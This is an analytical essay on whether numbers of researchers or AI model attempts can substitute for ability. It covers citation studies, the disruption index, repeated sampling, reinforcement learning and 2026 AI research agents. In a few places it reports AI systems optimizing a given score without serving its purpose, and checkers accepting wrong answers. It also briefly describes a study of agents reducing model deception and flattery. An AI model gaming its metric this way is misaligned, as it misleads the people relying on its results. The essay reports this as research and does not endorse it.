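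Chu and Evans tested this argument on 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations and the least-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half just over 20%. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

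In larger fields, a new paper was less likely to ever join the most-cited 0.1%. Those that did took less than a year in the largest fields, compared with a median of nine years in fields with 1,000 papers a year. Chu and Evans infer that papers in large fields no longer gain recognition gradually through researchers finding them in each other's reference lists.

Some of the extra stability probably arises by chance. The top papers in a large field receive more citations, so random yearly changes alter their ranking less. Fields also tend to grow as they age. In their supplementary information, Chu and Evans acknowledge that a young field may try many directions until it settles on a few productive ideas, which then attract more researchers. In that case, an established body of work would cause the growth instead of resulting from it. They still found an effect of field size after allowing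 for time, but they can't rule out this explanation.

Their best evidence for limited attention is that established researchers cited famous papers more often when their field was larger. An influx of weaker newcomers would not explain this change among people already in the field.

### Team size and disruption

Chu and Evans also used the disruption index, the measure that Li and colleagues applied to simultaneous breakthroughs. It sorts later papers into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper in question but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index is

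D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

and ranges from −1 to 1. A paper with F = 60, B = 20 and R = 20 scores 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a low one that it developed that work further.

| Papers in the field per year | Share with D above 0 | Share in the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number in the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
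| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows growth more favourably than the others. When a field publishes a hundred times as many papers, the share that are highly disruptive falls, but their number rises about sevenfold.

Wu, Wang and Evans made the disruption index well known with *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2019. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5%. About two-thirds of the difference in disruption between small and large teams remained when they compared papers by the same people in teams of different sizes, so differences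 in ability can't explain most of it.

A paper with a low score can still be important. One of their examples of a paper that developed earlier work reports an experiment on a new state of matter, the Bose–Einstein condensate, for which Wolfgang Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize. Later authors almost always cite it together with the work it built on.

A more serious problem is that the index depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose each later paper that cites a study has an independent 5% chance of also citing each of the study's references. If the study lists 10 references, 60% of those later papers cite none of them, but if it lists 30, only 21% cite none. The longer list lowers the score even though the study is no less original.

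Larger teams cite more references. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argue that this explains most of the earlier finding that larger teams are less disruptive. Using 47 million papers, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. It also rose with team size when they used a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores.

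Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had defended the original finding against earlier critics, who had counted only the first five years of citations. Papers by small teams take longer to attract attention, and the small teams' advantage returned when Lin and colleagues counted citations over ten years or more. But Huang and Xie found an advantage for large teams over every period from two years to thirty, so a short citation window doesn't explain their result.

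Huang and Xie's new index also identifies Nobel-winning papers and five other sets of recognised breakthroughs better than the old one does. But the Nobel-winning papers averaged 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for similar papers, so an index that scores large teams higher will tend to do well on this test. The claim that small teams are more disruptive now looks doubtful, but the opposite claim is not yet well established.

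Park and colleagues (2023) also used the index for their widely reported finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive over the decades. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers with a score of 1 that a software fault had hidden from the published charts. When they removed these, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers. They then checked 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 did have some. The average score had apparently fallen because databases had become more complete.

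*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) argues that the decline in disruptiveness is real. After adjusting for papers without references, it still reports scores about 0.013 lower in 1969 than at the start of the series in the 1940s, a small difference on a scale from −1 to 1. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, made their own corrections and found no trend beyond noise for papers published between 1995 and 2015. The decline is therefore weak evidence that a growing workforce has run short of original ideas.

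### Colleagues who help each other

Additional researchers can also make their colleagues more productive. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, used the British government's 2008 assessment of university research, in which expert panels graded each group's work. Average quality rose with group size up to about 13 people in applied mathematics and 25 in physics, then levelled off.

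Their explanation is that a group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs who can exchange ideas, so doubling a small group more than doubles its total strength. Beyond a certain size, nobody can keep up with all their colleagues, and each new person adds only about as much as the last.

In *Concentration versus dispersion of research resources*, Kenna and Berche argue that the size of a group matters much more than the ability of its members. If true, this would strongly support replacing talent with numbers. Size accounts for about half of the variation in quality between physics groups. But the data don't include a separate measure of the physicists' individual ability, and famous departments tend to attract both more people and better ones. Kenna and Berche accept that quality also makes groups grow, but they don't think this is the main effect.

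### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union makes it easier to separate the four explanations. For decades the Soviet state had restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West. About 1,050 of them emigrated after the collapse, 336 to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied what then happened to American mathematicians.

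Between 1992 and 2008 the newcomers published an average of 20 more papers each than the Americans and received 143 more citations, so they were not ordinary researchers. Isolation had given the two countries different specialities. The Soviets published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose work overlapped with Soviet research to those whose work did not. They used the members' earlier records to predict how many papers each group would write.

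| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The small fall in the total could be due to chance. An analysis of a longer period, up to 2008, shows a gain of 284 papers a year, which could also be due to chance. So the arrival of several hundred excellent mathematicians did not clearly increase the output of American mathematics.

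The main reason seems to be that there were few new jobs for the émigrés. American mathematics departments that trained doctoral students had 6,008 full-time academics with doctorates in 1990 and only 6,147 in 1994, and the number fell in the higher-ranked departments. Americans in the fields the émigrés joined became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. Competition for journal space probably also mattered. Across countries, losses were larger where more émigrés had settled, and also where mathematicians published mainly in international journals.

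Competition for jobs and attention seems to explain the Americans' losses, perhaps along with some duplicated work, since the losses were concentrated where the two groups worked on similar problems. Harder ideas and falling ability don't explain them, because theorems can't have become much harder to find within a few years and the newcomers were more able than average.

Counting papers may miss much of what the émigrés contributed. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a visitor from the Soviet Union, could help because Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. Like the crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem on InnoCentive, he was useful because he knew different things. Journals also have limited space, so the number of papers could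 stay level while the theorems in them improved. Total citations were about 4% higher than predicted, but this too could be chance. As Borjas and Doran point out, we can't know what later mathematicians would have built on the theorems that the displaced Americans never proved.

### Why these cases give no clean exponent

Economists would like to use cases like these to estimate the parallelization exponent λ, which determines how much the pace of progress rises with the number of researchers. In the case of Moore's law, if the number of researchers rose 18-fold and the pace stayed the same, the problems must have become 18^λ times as hard, so economists can't calculate λ without knowing how much harder the problems became.

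| Assumed λ | Implied increase in difficulty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18-fold |
| 0.75 | 8.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold |
| 0 | none |

Every row fits the data equally well. At λ = 0, chips became no harder to improve and the additional researchers contributed nothing. Economists would need a separate measure of difficulty to choose between the rows, and they don't have one. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1 in their main calculations and repeat them with 0.75 as a check, noting that there is no consensus on the right value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore uses an assumed value when it adopts their 0.75.

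Estimates from the figures on crowded fields depend on what counts as success. A hundredfold increase in papers goes with about 7 times as many papers in the most disruptive 5%, which implies an exponent of 0.42. Counting every paper with a disruption score above zero gives about 27 times as many, and an exponent of 0.71. The faults of the disruption index affect both estimates. Both also measure papers instead of researchers, and compare fields that differ in age and subject as well as size.

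An estimate requires an increase in the number of researchers, and the Soviet case lacks one because the émigrés largely took jobs that Americans would have had. Studies of team size can't provide an estimate either, because a list of ten authors doesn't show how much time each spent on the paper. The same ten people may write nine other papers that year.

Duplicated research is the usual reason for expecting λ to be below 1, but it has the least direct evidence of any explanation. None of these studies measured it. Clancy estimates that only 2–3% of discoveries are simultaneous, which suggests that different researchers rarely publish the same result, but this estimate leaves out projects that people abandoned after a rival published.

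The exponent may also depend on how quickly a field grows. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication and falling ability to matter more if research doubles within a year than if it doubles gradually, because gradual growth gives a field time to train people and open up new problems. A reliable estimate from four decades of chip-making might therefore be too high for a laboratory that suddenly multiplied its staff, even without the ceiling on parallel work that Trammell proposes.

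## Many samples from a weaker AI model against one from a stronger

AI researchers can compare numbers with talent fairly cleanly by giving a weaker language model many attempts at a problem and a stronger model one. A model's attempts differ because it chooses each word partly at random. Researchers can give it the same problem ten thousand times and count its successes, a method called repeated sampling, whereas economists can't rerun the history of chip-making with ten times as many engineers.

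The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, 100 tries will solve it 63% of the time and 500 tries 99% of the time, but more tries don't help if the chance is zero. Experiments can't fully distinguish a tiny chance from zero, since even ten thousand failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below about 0.03%.

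### The 2024 experiments

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early comparison, which used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs in open-source software. A model has to fix each bug by editing the code, and a fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try each. With 250 tries per bug, it produced at least one successful fix for 56%. The best system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43% with a single try.

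A few tries from the weaker model also cost less than one from the stronger. Five tries by DeepSeek cost 3.6 cents per fault and repaired 29.6% of the faults, while one try by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same software tools, cost 17 cents per fault and repaired 26.7%. But 250 tries by DeepSeek cost $1.80 per fault, about ten times as much as one by Claude.

Brown and colleagues also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama-3 model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With the same amount of computing, the smaller model solved more mathematics problems, including formal proofs, but the larger one almost always solved more competitive programming problems.

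Within a family of models, the curves of success against the logarithm of the number of tries had much the same shape, but weaker models' curves lay further to the right. This implies that a weaker model needs a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's tries to match it, as in the earlier Pareto example. If it needs 30 tries to match one by the stronger model, it needs about 3,000 to match 100.

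A constant rate can't hold for a model that never succeeds. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one try per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none with 10,000 tries, probably because they were trained on less code.

### Newer models

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) repeated the comparison on terminal tasks, in which a model types commands to configure servers, repair software or process data. Their weaker model, Tmax-9B, is small enough to run on a consumer device. The stronger one, GLM-5.2, is among the best models anyone can download. *PANINI-DR* (2026) compares a new system for answering research questions with a baseline system called SLEUTH. The table counts a problem as solved if any try was correct.

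| Weaker system | Tasks | One try | Many tries | Stronger system, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Software faults | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) | 43% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal tasks, easier set | 55.1% | 84.0% (32 tries) | 72.8% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal tasks, harder set | 31.5% | 61.8% (32 tries) | 62.3% |
| SLEUTH | Research questions | 61.3% | 70.0% (8 tries) | 73.3% |

The weaker model caught up on software faults and terminal tasks, where tests can identify a success, but only because the stronger model, GLM-5.2, had a single try. When each model had 32 tries, GLM-5.2 still led by 92.0% to 84.0% on the easier terminal tasks. Stronger models than GLM-5.2 also exist, and the best systems complete 87.4% of the harder terminal tasks.

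On research questions, eight runs of SLEUTH, the weaker system, scored lower than one run of the stronger system despite using 1.12 times as much computing. Choosing the most common of the eight answers gave 64.7% accuracy, and even always choosing the best of the eight would have left SLEUTH more than three points behind.

Suvarna and colleagues also measured how often a model could pick out a successful attempt by reading the records of all 32, without the tests. Another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded at least once on 85.0% of the easier terminal tasks, but when it chose among its own attempts, its choice was correct on only 54.2%. When GLM-5.2, the stronger model, chose among the same attempts, the figure rose to 64.6%, still well below the 72.8% that GLM-5.2 achieved by doing each task once.

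Larger models are not always stronger. In *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model specially trained on terminal tasks did better than a 480-billion-parameter model at almost every number of tries. A 7-billion-parameter model without that training hardly improved with more tries.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared repeated sampling with methods in which a model reviews and revises its own work. In small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none of these methods beat repeated sampling when given the same amount of computing.

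### Why the average improves so slowly

For any one problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. But the average failure rate over many problems usually falls much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed that both can be true if enough problems have a tiny but nonzero chance of success on each try.

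Suppose p, the chance that a single try solves a problem, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems. The average chance that k tries all fail is then 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. If every problem had p = 0.5, ten tries would leave only 0.1% unsolved. Progress is slower with an even spread because the easy problems are solved early and those that remain are mostly very hard.

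More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share still unsolved after k tries eventually falls as k^−b. An even spread corresponds to b = 1. At b = 0.5, more problems have a p close to zero, and halving the unsolved share takes four times as many tries. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a cluster of problems that the model almost never solves.

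The number of tries a weaker model needs depends heavily on how much the problems vary in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per try on 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

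A stronger model is often a weaker one that has had more training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a checker grades the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. If this only makes rare successes common, the original "base" model can match the trained one given enough tries. But if training adds abilities, the base model will fail on some problems no matter how many tries it gets.

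Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's rare successes common. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better with one try per problem, but their base models did better with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. During one training run, the success rate with a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

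*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with far more tries. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, a trained model solved 96% on the first try and its base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 tries. A model that averages 12% needs at least 25 tries to reach 96%, and more if some puzzles are harder than others. Across 3,404 questions of many kinds, a later version of the trained model solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve.

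One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for AI models, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of its problems in 1,024 tries. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore also required correct reasoning, as judged by another AI model. By this measure, the trained model led at every number of tries up to 1,024.

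Luck probably explains some of the base models' success, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes every test. They also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25.

Other experiments have found gains beyond the base model. *h1* (2025) reports that training on progressively longer chains of school mathematics problems produced a model that beat its base model even at 128 tries. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning left pass@256 about half a point below the base model on average. When they also supplied a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems near the limit of the model's ability, pass@256 was 9.8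 points above the base model. Some of that gain comes from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can acquire new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with the hardest problems because it compares a group of attempts at the same problem, and if all of them fail, there is nothing to reinforce. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in a puzzle game where small models had to learn to try the other tool when a key repeatedly failed to open a chest. A training run had an even chance of learning this when about 35 groups were expected to contain a success. At the levels where switching tools was rarest, none of 90 runs learned it. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the least extreme of those levels.

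In the successful runs, the model usually learned to switch tools in all nine kinds of puzzle. In one run, it learned to switch even in a kind of puzzle where it had never tried the other tool during training. A general habit that succeeds in some problems can therefore spread to others, so the choice between "adding abilities" and "making rare successes common" is too simple.

Researchers still disagree about whether training can combine separate skills into a new one. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models that already knew each of two functions learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one after the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports no such gain unless the model had first seen some examples of combined problems. Qu's own tests suggest that the gain depends on whether the model ever produces a complete solution during training.

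On balance, the common training methods of 2025 seem mainly to have made models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. If so, the base model could match many of the resulting gains with enough tries. But most of these experiments used fairly small models, and the leading systems of 2026 may be different.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so more tries can only help. Most other checkers sometimes accept wrong answers, which limits how much extra tries can help. Suppose the weaker model is right 5% of the time, and a set of tests accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Of every 1,000 attempts, the tests accept 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 34% of the time. A stronger model that is right 40% of the time on its first try will do better, however many attempts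 the weaker model makes.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this limit in real programming tasks. The researchers let models try repeatedly until a program passed a basic set of tests, then checked that program with a much more thorough set. Among programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. For several of the weaker models, even unlimited tries would not have matched a single try by GPT-4o.

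More tries can even do harm. The model solves the easy problems early, so later tries go to hard ones, where a wrong program is more likely to be the first to pass the tests. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is five tries or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues examined.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar calculated that the basic tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Tests that are good enough for a weak model may therefore be too lenient for a stronger one.

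Voting and AI judges often fail to pick out a correct answer from many tries. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct's tries per mathematics problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which the best selection method Brown and colleagues tried chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. As in the chess votes, choosing the most common answer misses rare good ones.

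Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them had each been accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference on these problems. On difficult science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the improvement was as much as 4.8 points.

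An imperfect checker can also change which model is the better choice for a given amount of computing. On the mathematics problems, one answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 takes as much computing as about eight from the smaller version. The smaller model was the better choice when every correct answer counted, but when Iyengar simulated a checker that made mistakes, the larger model was close to the best choice once the computing budget was large.

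### Repeated ideas and shared failures

Research often begins with an open question that has no single right answer, so a model needs to produce different ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model generated 4,000 ideas on each of several research topics. The researchers converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8 (identical texts score 1). Only 200 of the 4,000 (5%) were not duplicates, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model generated more.

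A model that drew at random from 200 equally likely ideas would produce about 127 of them in its first 200 attempts and nearly all of them within 1,000, so another 3,000 attempts would add almost nothing. If the quality of ideas follows a normal curve, the best of 200 distinct ideas is on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.6 for the best of 4,000. But the count of 200 depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same, and two similar descriptions can differ in a detail that decides whether an experiment works.

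Better prompting can reduce the repetition. The system described in *Nova* (2024) plans a new literature search before each round of ideas, and it produced 3.4 times as many distinct novel ideas as the same approach without planning. But *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorted ideas by the kind of gap they identified and the kind of contribution they proposed, and still found that AI-generated ideas covered a substantially narrower range than human ones.

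Using several different models is only a partial remedy, because they tend to fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's mathematics data, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the tries between the two models raised success by 1.6 points, compared with about 5 points if their failures had been independent.

Much larger collections of AI systems also leave some problems unsolved. In a related benchmark of 500 software faults, none of the 175 systems that developers had submitted fixed 26 of the faults, and fewer than 5% of the systems fixed another 41. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because some problems are hard for AI systems and people alike. The figures also show only which problems the systems solve, not whether they have the same ideas, so a mixture of models might still produce more varied research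 proposals than one model.

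## AI systems set to work on open research questions

The repeated-sampling experiments kept a model's ability fixed and changed only the number of tries, but they used problems whose answers were known or easy to test. In 2026, AI companies began giving open research questions to agents, which are AI models that use tools and work through long tasks in many steps. A comparable experiment would give the same open questions to one agent, then to ten copies of it, then to a thousand. Most of the year's results instead come from one model and one team size, so they mainly show what very able models can do, not what extra copies add. The results range from proofs that a computer can check line by line to research plans that experts disagree about.

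### Four thousand problems, mostly with one prompt each

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9.3% of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put full solutions at 63% of the 372 and special cases at another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems OpenAI tried.

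Some of these results would have made a mathematician famous. One paper proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. But OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more computing than the others and is poor evidence of what one prompt can achieve.

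The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole sweep cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. For an earlier batch, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding ten solutions with a different model at about $2,000.

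The sweep tried each of the 4,000 problems once, so it measures the model's average chance of success. That average gives almost no information about how much repeated tries at one problem would help, which is what someone who needs a particular theorem wants to know. The table gives the share of the 4,000 problems on which the model would make progress after more tries, under three assumptions that all fit the 9.3%.

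| How difficulty varies between problems | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard for the model | 9.3% | 62% | nearly 100% |
| Widely spread, with most very hard | 9.3% | 25% | 41% |
| Each either certain or impossible | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

The middle row uses the power-law spread from the previous section, with b about 0.1. The models in those experiments fit this row better than the other two, but one try at each problem is too few to tell whether OpenAI's model does too.

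InnoCentive showed one problem to many people to find somebody whose knowledge happened to suit it. OpenAI did the reverse, showing one model many problems and collecting those that happened to suit it. This works well for anyone who doesn't mind which problems get solved, but a mathematician who cared about only one of the 4,000 problems had roughly a 1 in 11 chance of seeing any progress on it.

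The sweep also didn't include a weaker model for comparison. If OpenAI had given the same problems to many copies of an older model, we could have estimated how many copies it takes to match the new model. As things stand, the sweep's success is evidence of the new model's ability.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A month before the sweep, OpenAI had used large numbers of agents on a single problem. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A group of 10,000 agents proved that it can, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to the same internal model.

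The agents worked on Navier–Stokes for about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages about it and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to OpenAI figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. At the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that many tokens would cost about $6.5 million. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the October sweep took between 1 and 20 million tokens, so Navier–Stokes took between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many.

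The problems were different, so this does not isolate the effect of using more agents of the same ability. That would require results from one agent, and perhaps from a hundred, working on Navier–Stokes for the same 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents worked on it, they sent an average of 270 messages each, so their attempts were not independent. They may have succeeded by dividing the proof among themselves, or because one agent had the right idea and told the others.

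The same effort gives some evidence of what large numbers of agents can't do. OpenAI set its agents to work on a few other problems and all the open Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The agents used about 170 billion tokens on the problems other than Navier–Stokes, yet five of the Millennium problems were still unsolved in October. More agents might have solved some of those, or the model might have had no realistic chance at any of them.

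### Proofs that a team can divide

About 42% of the October results came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on that argument (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Lean would have rejected the argument before other manuscripts relied on it.

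OpenAI also checked its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. According to the figures Willison quotes, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version, while the agents had taken 88 hours to find the proof.

Work of this kind is easy to divide because a long proof consists of smaller results, called lemmas, whose statements can be fixed in advance. One agent can prove a lemma while another uses it in a later argument, and neither has to read or trust the other's work. Suppose a proof has 10,000 lemmas and an agent proves each correctly 99.9% of the time. Without checks, the chance that the whole proof is free of errors is about 1 in 22,000. With Lean checking each proof, the agents only have to redo about ten lemmas. Human mathematicians had no such check when they classified the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Their proof ran to thousands of pages,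 and a gap remained until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004.

But translating a known proof into Lean is easier than finding one, and GPT-6 Astra started from an argument that OpenAI's unreleased model had already found. Similarly, many ordinary agents might be able to complete a proof that someone exceptional has outlined, even if none of them could have outlined it themselves.

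A single project of this kind can't show how much team size matters. Suppose 50 agents wrote a long Lean proof in 20 days. One agent would have needed 1,000 days if the parallelization exponent λ is 1, but only about 140 if λ is 0.5. Rerunning half of the project with a quarter of the agents would help determine λ, and it should be cheap compared with most experiments on human researchers.

### Nine agents with and without different starting points

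Most research has no proof checker, but researchers can sometimes agree on a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied an AI safety problem, how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. A method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000.

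Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents and gave each agent in one team a different direction to start from. That team improved much faster and finished with a higher score. In the other team, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. The arithmetic of correlated draws would lead us to expect this difference, since nine agents with the same idea are worth little more than one. The evidence is thin, though, with only one team of each kind.

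They also suggest that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours. Their own results give two reasons to doubt this. Without help, even nine agents converged on the same few ideas. A single training run could also take up to two hours, so a project that needs twenty rounds of learning from earlier runs could take more than a day, however many agents worked on it. Their test problem can't settle the question either, because a team already scored 0.97 out of 1, which leaves a larger team almost no room to improve.

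When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger commercial model, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been noise. The agents had improved the score they were given to optimize, but as in TopCoder's gene-prediction contest, the improvement did not carry over to the purpose behind that score.

### Ten measurable failures and 28 human researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten common faults of AI models to correct, including deception, flattery and invented facts. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and posted their scores to a shared forum. They continued for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped rising. All ten faults became less common, including on a test the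 agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 per agent per hour, excluding the machines used for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour.

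However, the agents tried 1,063 methods on these seven faults, while people contributed 30. If every idea, human or AI, had been an independent draw from the same distribution, the agents' chance of having the best idea for a given fault would have equaled their share of the attempts, and they would have won all seven comparisons about 77% of the time. So winning all seven doesn't show that their individual ideas were any better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards, and that people had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing how they performed.

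Anthropic's summary makes the contrast look larger, reporting that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model and perfect honesty, while human researchers closed 20%. The corresponding chart in the paper compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea, but the best of the six human ideas for reducing deception closed at least half of the gap.

A laboratory that only wants a good method may not care whether it came from talent or persistence. By that standard, the study is among the better evidence that many cheap attempts can replace a few expensive ones, provided there is a reliable score for picking the best one. But the main experiment used five agents throughout, so the study can't show what fifty would have found.

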